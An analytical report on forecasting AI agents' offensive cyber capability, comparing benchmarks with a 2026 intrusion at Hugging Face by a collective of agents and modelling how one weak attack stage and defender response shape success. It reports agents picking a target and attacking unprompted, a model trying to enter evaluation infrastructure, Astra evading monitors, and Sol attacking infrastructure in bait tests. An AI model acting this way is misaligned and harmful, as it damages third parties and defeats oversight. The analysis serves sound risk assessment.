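If 700 independent agents each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is still about 50%. The real agents were not independent, because they read one another's messages, but a low success rate for one agent can still make success almost certain for a large group.

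The benchmarks did not test how well the agents work together. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* acknowledges that its scenarios do not yet fully cover several models coordinating their actions, and AISI reports results for individual runs. The scores therefore gave no basis for expecting coordinators to assign "lanes" or agents to sign their messages.

Benchmarks and controlled tests only partly covered operational security. AISI's ranges had no defenders to hide from. Irregular tests evasion, but an evasion score doesn't predict whether an agent will try to hide when its instructions don't mention hiding.

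The benchmarks did not test how agents choose a target, because a benchmark supplies one. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents chose the company themselves, for a mistaken reason. The nearest warning Epoch AI mentions is a case in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge and the model responded by trying to get into the evaluation infrastructure. Reading about that behaviour would have prepared someone better for what happened in July than comparing success rates.

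### Strengths and weaknesses of each kind of evidence

Irregular observes that people often dismiss good test results as artificial and impressive incidents as anecdotes. Both complaints have some basis, but they concern different weaknesses.

| | Controlled tests | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Simulated networks or selected products | Real networks and real damage |
| Repeatability | Evaluators can rerun the same task with any model | Victims cannot rerun an attack |
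| Number of attempts | Known | Usually unknown |
| Defenders | Usually absent or simulated | Present, though sometimes slow |
| Effort to draw out full ability | Safeguards off, but often with limits on time and tokens | Depends on the attacker's skill and money |
| Contamination | Tasks or similar flaws may be in the training data | The network is new, but the techniques may be familiar |

The difference in defenders between real incidents and tests is sometimes smaller than it looks. The agents at Hugging Face faced little active opposition for days, although the company eventually shut them out, which wouldn't happen on an undefended range. CyScenarioBench should narrow this difference, because its monitoring tools react to the attacker, but Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce how real defenders behave.

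Tests can overstate or understate what attackers get from a model. Evaluators usually turn safeguards off, which most criminals using a commercial model can't do. But they may also stop the agent early, which a wealthy attacker has no reason to do. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

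Contamination is hard to rule out for a public benchmark. The best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and Irregular warns that models may have been trained on public challenges of this kind. Wang and colleagues think the risk is lower for ExploitGym because most of its tasks have no widely available solution. A real company's network can't be in the training data in the same way, but its flaws can resemble published ones, as they did at Hugging Face.

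Making a test more realistic can also make it dangerous, as AISI's July test with open internet access showed. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August, nine days after the test began, that one of its models was involved.

### Using an incident to design a test

A real incident shows that an AI agent succeeded at least once, but not how many times it tried. A controlled test can estimate how often the agent succeeds. On CyScenarioBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%.

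A grader could go about it like this:

1. Use the logs to set a capability floor for each skill, allowing for borrowed tools and human help.
2. List the skills the incident required that existing tests don't cover.
3. Build an isolated copy of the important stage, with similar software, permissions and defences.
4. Run the agent many times from the same starting point and count the successes.
5. Change one condition at a time, such as the model, the harness, the budget or the number of agents.

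The most useful stage of the Hugging Face incident to rebuild as a controlled test might be the one between finding an exposed credential and running code on a production worker. Evaluators could compare single agents, groups that share a message board, and groups of the same size without one. They would need the last of these to tell whether a group did better because its agents shared information or because it made more attempts.

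If an agent succeeds in 3 of 20 replays of an incident, its estimated success rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5–36%. If it fails all 20, its true success rate could still be as high as about 16%. A failed replay therefore doesn't disprove the minimum capability that the incident established. Success may be rare, or the copy of the environment may lack something the agent relied on.

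#### Choosing which steps to test

Evaluators can't rebuild every incident, so they need a way to choose. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed one in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They combined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, with other data on breaches to select seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. For each type, they used detailed records of past breaches and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from an attacker. Tests should then concentrate on these stages and measure how much AI reduces the time, effort or knowledge they require.

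Testing the bottlenecks in real attacks is a better starting point than testing whatever is easiest to score. If a model becomes excellent at a step that was already easy, attackers gain little, but a moderate improvement at a bottleneck could let many more of them complete an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests covered exploiting flaws extensively, but had too little coverage of reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a compromised system. That criticism still partly holds, since few of the newer results concern evasion.

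"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" reports that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 private challenges and only one of the 12 hardest. That score is now only of historical interest. The paper also draws on 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. Many of these are requests for help, such as researching a known flaw or making a fraudulent email more persuasive, so they show what attackers wanted from AI, not what worked. The cases also have a reporting bias, because Google can most easily see the attackers who use its own model.

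#### Rebuilding without giving away the answer

CyScenarioBench comes closest to the replay described above. Irregular studies a real incident, extracts the attacker's decisions and constraints, and turns them into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new environment with the same kind of structure but a different layout, and keeps the scenarios private. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, and the Hugging Face logs contain almost no evidence about that skill. Irregular also records how an agent goes wrong, for example by choosing a bad branch or acting on false assumptions about the network's state.

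Changing the layout matters because incident reports can contaminate a test. Hugging Face's timeline may be in the training data of models trained after July 2026, so an exact copy of the intrusion would partly test recall. But the more the evaluators change, the less the result applies to the original incident. A sensible compromise is to run several variants and check whether the success rate stays about the same.

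The research model has been deactivated, so evaluators replaying the Hugging Face intrusion would have to use another model and couldn't grade the original attacker. They could still learn how much a message board helps a group of agents, and whether that help grows as models improve.

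## Why uneven skill makes the threat hard to forecast

Replays and cyber ranges can measure how often an agent completes a particular step, but a threat forecast has to estimate how many attacks will succeed against real organisations. An average grade is a poor basis for that estimate if the agent is excellent at some steps and bad at others, because a single step it can't do may stop an attack.

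### The jagged frontier

The idea that different tasks are hard for machines and for people is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at draughts than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox.

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study led by researchers at Harvard Business School. They gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it did more work, faster and to a higher standard. On another task, chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The tasks seemed about equally difficult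 to people, so apparent difficulty was a bad guide to whether AI could do them.

In that study, a bad answer to one task did not affect the others. The steps of an intrusion depend on one another, so a single weakness hurts the agent's overall performance much more.

### How one weak stage limits an attack

Suppose that an attack has five stages. At each stage, the attacker keeps trying until a try succeeds or the defenders stop the attack. Each try succeeds with chance *p*, and each failed try leads the defenders to stop the attack with chance *d*. The attacker passes the stage on the first try with chance *p*, on the second with chance (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*p*, and so on. Adding these up gives:

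chance of passing a stage = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The chance of completing the attack is the product of the five results.

If *d* = 0.05, one failure in 20 ends the attack. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tries at four stages will pass each of them more than 99% of the time. If only 1% of its tries succeed at the remaining stage, it will pass that stage about 17% of the time and complete the attack about 16% of the time. Its average skill across the five stages is 0.722. An agent with that skill at every stage would complete the attack about 91% of the time.

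Raising the weak stage from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the overall chance from 16% to about 67%, although the average only rises from 0.722 to 0.74. Improving the four strong stages from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the average more, to 0.794, but the overall chance only rises to about 17%.

Steady progress on one skill can therefore look like a sudden change in the threat. If the weak skill started at 0.001 and improved tenfold each year, the overall chance would go from 2% to 16% to 67%. The average would only go from 0.720 to 0.722 to 0.740, so somebody watching it would probably conclude that little had changed.

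The defences matter as much as the skills. The table gives the overall chance of success for four attackers at three values of *d*.

| Skill at the five stages | *d* = 0.001 | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.01 | 91% | 16% | 4% |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 99% | 67% | 33% |
| All at 0.722 | 99.8% | 91% | 69% |
| All at 0.1 | 96% | 16% | 0.6% |

The attackers in the first and last rows have the same record at *d* = 0.05, although their average skills are 0.722 and 0.1. The uniformly mediocre attacker does slightly better against weak defences, but the uneven attacker is more than seven times as likely to succeed against strong ones. So even a forecaster with an accurate success rate for an agent against one kind of target can't tell from it how the agent will do against another.

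#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the stages as independent, but one powerful credential can get an attacker through several at once. If a credential left only two stages to pass, the attacker with 0.1 at every stage would succeed 48% of the time at *d* = 0.05, instead of 16%. Attackers can also choose a route that avoids what they are bad at. An agent that is very bad at phishing may never need to phish anyone, and the agents at Hugging Face did not need to.

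The chances are also fixed, which is unrealistic because agents may learn from their failures and defenders usually become more alert after the first alarm.

The most doubtful assumption is that each new try is independent of the earlier ones. Suppose instead that "0.1" means the agent can do a stage immediately on 10% of networks and never on the rest. Trying again is then useless, and the chance of passing all five stages is 1 in 100,000, even if nobody is watching. The true chance is probably between this and the 96% in the table, since the agents at Hugging Face sometimes found another way when blocked and sometimes just repeated themselves.

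### Cheap persistence

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* argues that the zero-days mattered less than how little each failure set the agent back. A skilled human who spends an hour on a dead end can't spend that hour on another target, but an agent can try again at once, rebuild its tools and return to paths it had abandoned. It can make thousands of attempts within days, before defenders piece together the evidence. Large organisations have decades of old systems and forgotten permissions, so an agent that searches them cheaply and quickly enough doesn't have to be better than the best human. Recorded Future expects the first effect to be "volume rather than brilliance".

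In the last row of the table, an attacker who fails nine times out of ten at every stage still gets through 96% of the time if only one failure in 1,000 leads the defenders to stop the attack. It needs only about ten tries per stage. If one failure in 20 leads them to stop it (*d* = 0.05), the same attacker usually loses. A failure that uses almost no computing power can still end the attack if it alerts the defenders.

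Hugging Face seems to have been nearer the weak end. Recorded Future counts all of the roughly 17,600 actions as directed at the company's infrastructure. This overcounts, because the total includes earlier activity elsewhere. If Hugging Face's systems could have registered, say, 6,000 failures, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 400 at *d* = 0.001 and 55% at *d* = 0.0001. Any number in the thousands implies that a single failure carried very little risk.

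Speed may be part of the reason. In the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman studied, the median gap between commands was about 17 times shorter for agents than for humans. If defenders take a fixed time to respond, regardless of how many tries fail, an agent gets about 17 times as many tries in that time. In effect, its *d* falls from 0.05 to about 0.003, and the overall chance of success for the attacker with 0.1 at every stage rises from 16% to about 88%. Speed doesn't help if each failure sets off an alarm that somebody acts on.

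Recorded Future recommends layered defences, in which each boundary limits what the attacker inherits from the last step and produces evidence when someone crosses it. The evidence is essential because adding boundaries does little to stop a patient attacker if nobody is monitoring them. Doubling the number of stages from five to ten reduces the attacker's chance of success from 16% to 2% at *d* = 0.05, but only from 96% to 91% at *d* = 0.001.

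Recorded Future sells software for connecting these weak signals, and it concedes that nobody can guarantee its approach would have prevented the incident. It also concedes that the conditions were unusual and that one case does not prove autonomous cybercrime has arrived at scale. Its argument still explains well why an agent with obvious weaknesses got so far, but it doesn't estimate how often defenders act on failures, which a forecast would require.

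### Whether noise will keep agents detectable

If agents stay noisy and careless, they might be easy to catch even if they are very good at finding flaws. The distinctive traces that Dekel and Fakterman found partly support this, as does the lack of progress on evasion in Irregular's tests. At *d* = 0.2, the attacker with 0.1 at every stage succeeds less than 1% of the time.

A trace stops an attack only if a person or system notices it, judges it to be serious and acts in time. Suppose half of an agent's failures leave a useful trace, the defenders notice half of those traces, and they act on one in five of the ones they notice. Then *d* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If they act on only one in 250, *d* is 0.001, and the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 16% to 96% even though the agent is no quieter. Something similar happened at Hugging Face, where nobody acted on an alert.

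George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, argues that the damage at Hugging Face stayed limited because the agents had a limited goal, not because security tools stopped them (Alspach, 2026, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*). He was speaking at his own company's conference, where he was promoting AI for defenders. Hugging Face did eventually shut the agents out, so its defences had some effect. But by then the agents had spent about two days in its systems, and an agent told to destroy data could have done so in that time.

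Agents may not stay careless. The agents at Hugging Face had little reason to hide from human investigators, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to. The view that agents will be detected is reasonable for today's agents and alert defenders, but much less convincing as a forecast for organisations that already miss ordinary intruders.

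### When somebody else supplies the missing skill

An agent with one weak skill may only need a partner who has that skill. The agent with 0.9 at four stages and 0.01 at the fifth could work with a person who succeeds on half of their tries at the fifth stage but on only 1% at each of the others. At *d* = 0.05, the agent succeeds 16% of the time alone, and the person less than 0.1%. If each handles the stages they are better at, they succeed about 93% of the time. A forecaster could not predict this from separate overall grades for the two.

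In *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, Geller (2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that hackers with little skill will probably pose a much greater threat within a year. CrowdStrike's October 2026 report describes four attackers who used agents to make decisions and run commands. Two had sophisticated harnesses, while the other two had simple ones but still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concludes that the main barrier to scaling up such a campaign is the token budget, not the difficulty of the engineering.

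The stage model can test this claim if the number of tries is limited. With *n* tries:

chance of passing a stage = *p*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

For a stage with *p* = 0.01, increasing the budget from 20 tries to 200 raises the chance of passing from 18% to 81% at *d* = 0.001. At *d* = 0.05, the chance rises only from 12% to 17%, because the defenders usually end the attack before the budget runs out. So CrowdStrike's conclusion is plausible for poorly defended targets but less plausible for well-defended ones.

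Four attackers are also a small sample, and CrowdStrike presumably chose them because they had done something worth reporting. A simple harness doesn't mean the user is unskilled, since an expert may not need anything more elaborate. Talos's finding that results depend largely on the user's existing skill could therefore be true of the same attackers. The warning would be easier to check if it included numbers, such as how many organisations low-skilled attackers will breach by October 2027 and how many they breached in the year before.

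A week later, CrowdStrike disclosed a campaign in which a human and a harness worked together on a large scale. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a group that used ARTEX, a harness for running many agents, with DeepSeek and another commercial language model. According to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), ARTEX is open source and the group, which has links to China, has been active since 2021. Within 11 days from 17 October, a human operator directed agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

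The agents shared information and switched paths when blocked, which gave them more useful tries. They also avoided machines with software that monitors for attacks, which lowers *d* without making the agents better at hacking. In one intrusion, they used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. That is 14 times the largest total token budget in UK AISI's study of its cyber ranges, although the two figures may not count tokens in the same way. Forecasts based on tests with small token budgets could underestimate what such a group can do.

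The group targeted the 200 organisations but did not necessarily breach them. If each attack had a 16% chance of success, the group would expect about 32 break-ins. Even at 1%, it would expect two. A 1% chance would be useless to a spy agency that wants one particular company's secrets, but it may be enough for a criminal who will take anybody's data.

### A forecast with a human yardstick

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, forecasts when agents will be able to run whole campaigns without human supervision at the level of sophisticated criminal groups. The minimum level is RAND's OC3, equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million. The agents must also be able to sustain themselves by setting up their own infrastructure, acquiring money and computing power, coordinating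 copies of themselves and avoiding shutdown.

The threshold differs between the report and a shorter article based on it. The report treats a million dollars as the most the human group would spend, while Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes "roughly tens of" hackers with "at least" a million dollars. Either way, the comparison depends on an agent having the same mix of skills as a human group.

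Ee and colleagues use time horizons to estimate a date. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. They set the target at one month of work, or about 192 hours. For software tasks, METR had measured a time horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, reaching 192 hours would take 4.9 doublings, or until late 2028. For cyber tasks, UK AISI's figure was 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025, doubling every eight months. Reaching the target would then take 7.2 doublings, or until the second quarter of 2030.

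Ee and colleagues call this a sketch, but their figures can be used to test how much the result depends on the skill chosen. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2's time horizon on software tasks was only 55 minutes. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, though they seemed to be growing at a similar rate. The last two rows of the table apply the same arithmetic to these figures.

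| Skill that sets the date | Time horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|
| Software tasks, 50% reliability | Late 2028 |
| Cyber tasks, 50% reliability | Second quarter of 2030 |
| Software tasks, 80% reliability | Mid-2030 |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 50% reliability | Late 2031 to late 2032 |

The dates are about four years apart, although every row uses the same target and roughly the same rate of progress. Ee and colleagues recognise that if an agent needs a minimum level of every skill, the slowest skill to improve will determine the date. They add that the tests don't cover long-term operational security, coordination between agents or adapting to an opponent. So the skill most likely to cause a delay may be one with no trend to extrapolate.

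There are also reasons to expect earlier dates. An attacker who can retry cheaply may not need 50% reliability, and Ee and colleagues suggest tracking the expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A month-long campaign can also consist of many shorter tasks. The agents at Hugging Face left their findings on a message board, and other agents used them to continue the work. If agents can divide a campaign into pieces of a few hours, the time horizon of a single agent matters less than how well they hand over the work.

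It is hard to say whether the Hugging Face intrusion already met the threshold. The collective coordinated hundreds of agents without human direction, and its hacking was arguably at about OC3. But the campaign lasted only days, against defences that were slow to respond, and OpenAI unwittingly supplied the computing power. An analyst could reasonably say that the offensive half of the definition was met two years ahead of the forecast while the self-sustaining half remains unproven, so a single forecast date can't be right for both.

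### The lag of open-weight models

Progress has also been faster since Ee and colleagues made their forecast, with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scoring well above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. If the faster pace continues, a forecast that extends a steady doubling time from 2025 would give dates that are too late, but one jump isn't enough to show that it will continue.

The jump also makes it harder to predict when anybody will be able to download a model this capable. Epoch AI reports estimates by UK AISI and Irregular that put GLM 5.2, the open-weight model Hugging Face used to analyse its logs, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Those two models came out four to seven months before GLM 5.2. Epoch AI warns that the break in the trend makes it uncertain whether an open-weight equivalent of Mythos or Sol will arrive after a similar lag.

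Suppose open-weight models are six months behind closed ones, and the closed models then make a year's normal progress all at once. If the open-weight developers continue at the old pace, they will need 18 months to catch up. If they can copy whatever caused the jump, they may still need only six. We can't tell from the past lag which will happen, because it comes from a period without such a jump.

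Epoch AI expects many more attacks as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if capabilities at the level of Mythos and Sol become widely available. Access controls at OpenAI and Anthropic currently prevent this. The concern is sensible for well-defended targets, but models capable of breaching weakly defended ones may already be widely available. The low-skilled attacker in the OALABS study breached at least 14 companies mainly with Opus 4.5, and GLM 5.2 is supposedly at least as capable.

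Even this comparison relies on an overall grade. GLM 5.2 could match Opus 4.5 on average and still be much worse at the one step that made those breaches possible. But no provider can ban attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines, so they may get more out of a slightly weaker model.

### How OpenAI's thresholds treat a mixed profile

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. As Just Security summarises it, a model is High if it can develop working zero-day exploits for attacking well-defended systems remotely, or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach that level, in February 2026. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and then said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still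 in development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI has given. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

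A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to be rated Critical, so models with very different weaknesses can get the same rating. A model that is excellent at exploits but loses track of every long campaign can qualify under the first condition, while a model that plans and runs whole attacks with a handful of exploits can qualify under the second. These models would fail in different places and call for different defences. The second condition is also much more sensitive to weaknesses, because failing at one stage can stop the whole attack.

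The published evidence on Astra mostly concerns exploits. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen similar material in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra managed to run its own code through these flaws far more often than Sol did, and it also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results strongly support a Critical rating under the first condition, but they don't show that Astra can run a long campaign against people who are trying to stop it.

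OpenAI's approach makes sense for deciding on safeguards. A skilled attacker can supply the planning that a model lacks, so averaging the grade of a model that writes superb exploits down to "moderate" would be a serious risk. OpenAI also makes the rating conditional on "the right tools and access", which accounts for the harness. But a forecaster can't use the rating to predict how many attacks will succeed. To do that, they need to know which condition the model met, what it is still bad at, and how easily someone else could make up for those weaknesses.

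### What a forecast by skill would track

A forecast by skill would replace the single date with several measurements, each of which could change separately.

| What to track | How to measure it | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Success per try at each stage | Replays and ranges that score stages separately | The weakest unavoidable stage limits the rest |
| Whether repeated tries help | Many tries on one network, compared with one try on each of many | Shows how much persistence is worth |
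| What a novice or a public harness adds | The same task with and without them | Shows which weaknesses attackers can fill |
| How often defenders act on a failure | Exercises on networks with normal staffing | Separates well-defended targets from easy ones |
| Cost per success | Total spending, including failed attempts | Shows which attacks are worth the money |
| Open-weight lag for each skill | The same tests on open-weight and closed models | Dates wider access to that skill |

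These measurements would also make a forecast easier to correct. A forecaster might predict that by the end of 2027, open-weight agents will steal credentials from a typical company network in half of their attempts, but still fail nine times out of ten when a security team is watching. If the first part came true and the second didn't, the forecaster would know they had misjudged either the agents' skill at evasion or the defenders.

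None of this predicts how often an agent will attack without instructions, as happened at Hugging Face, because that depends on propensity. OpenAI tested propensity by adding bait to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A forecast based on capability alone would have predicted more such attacks from Astra. In a later update to its system card, however, OpenAI cautioned that Astra's lack of failures in these tests doesn't establish that it is reliable in other settings, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested.
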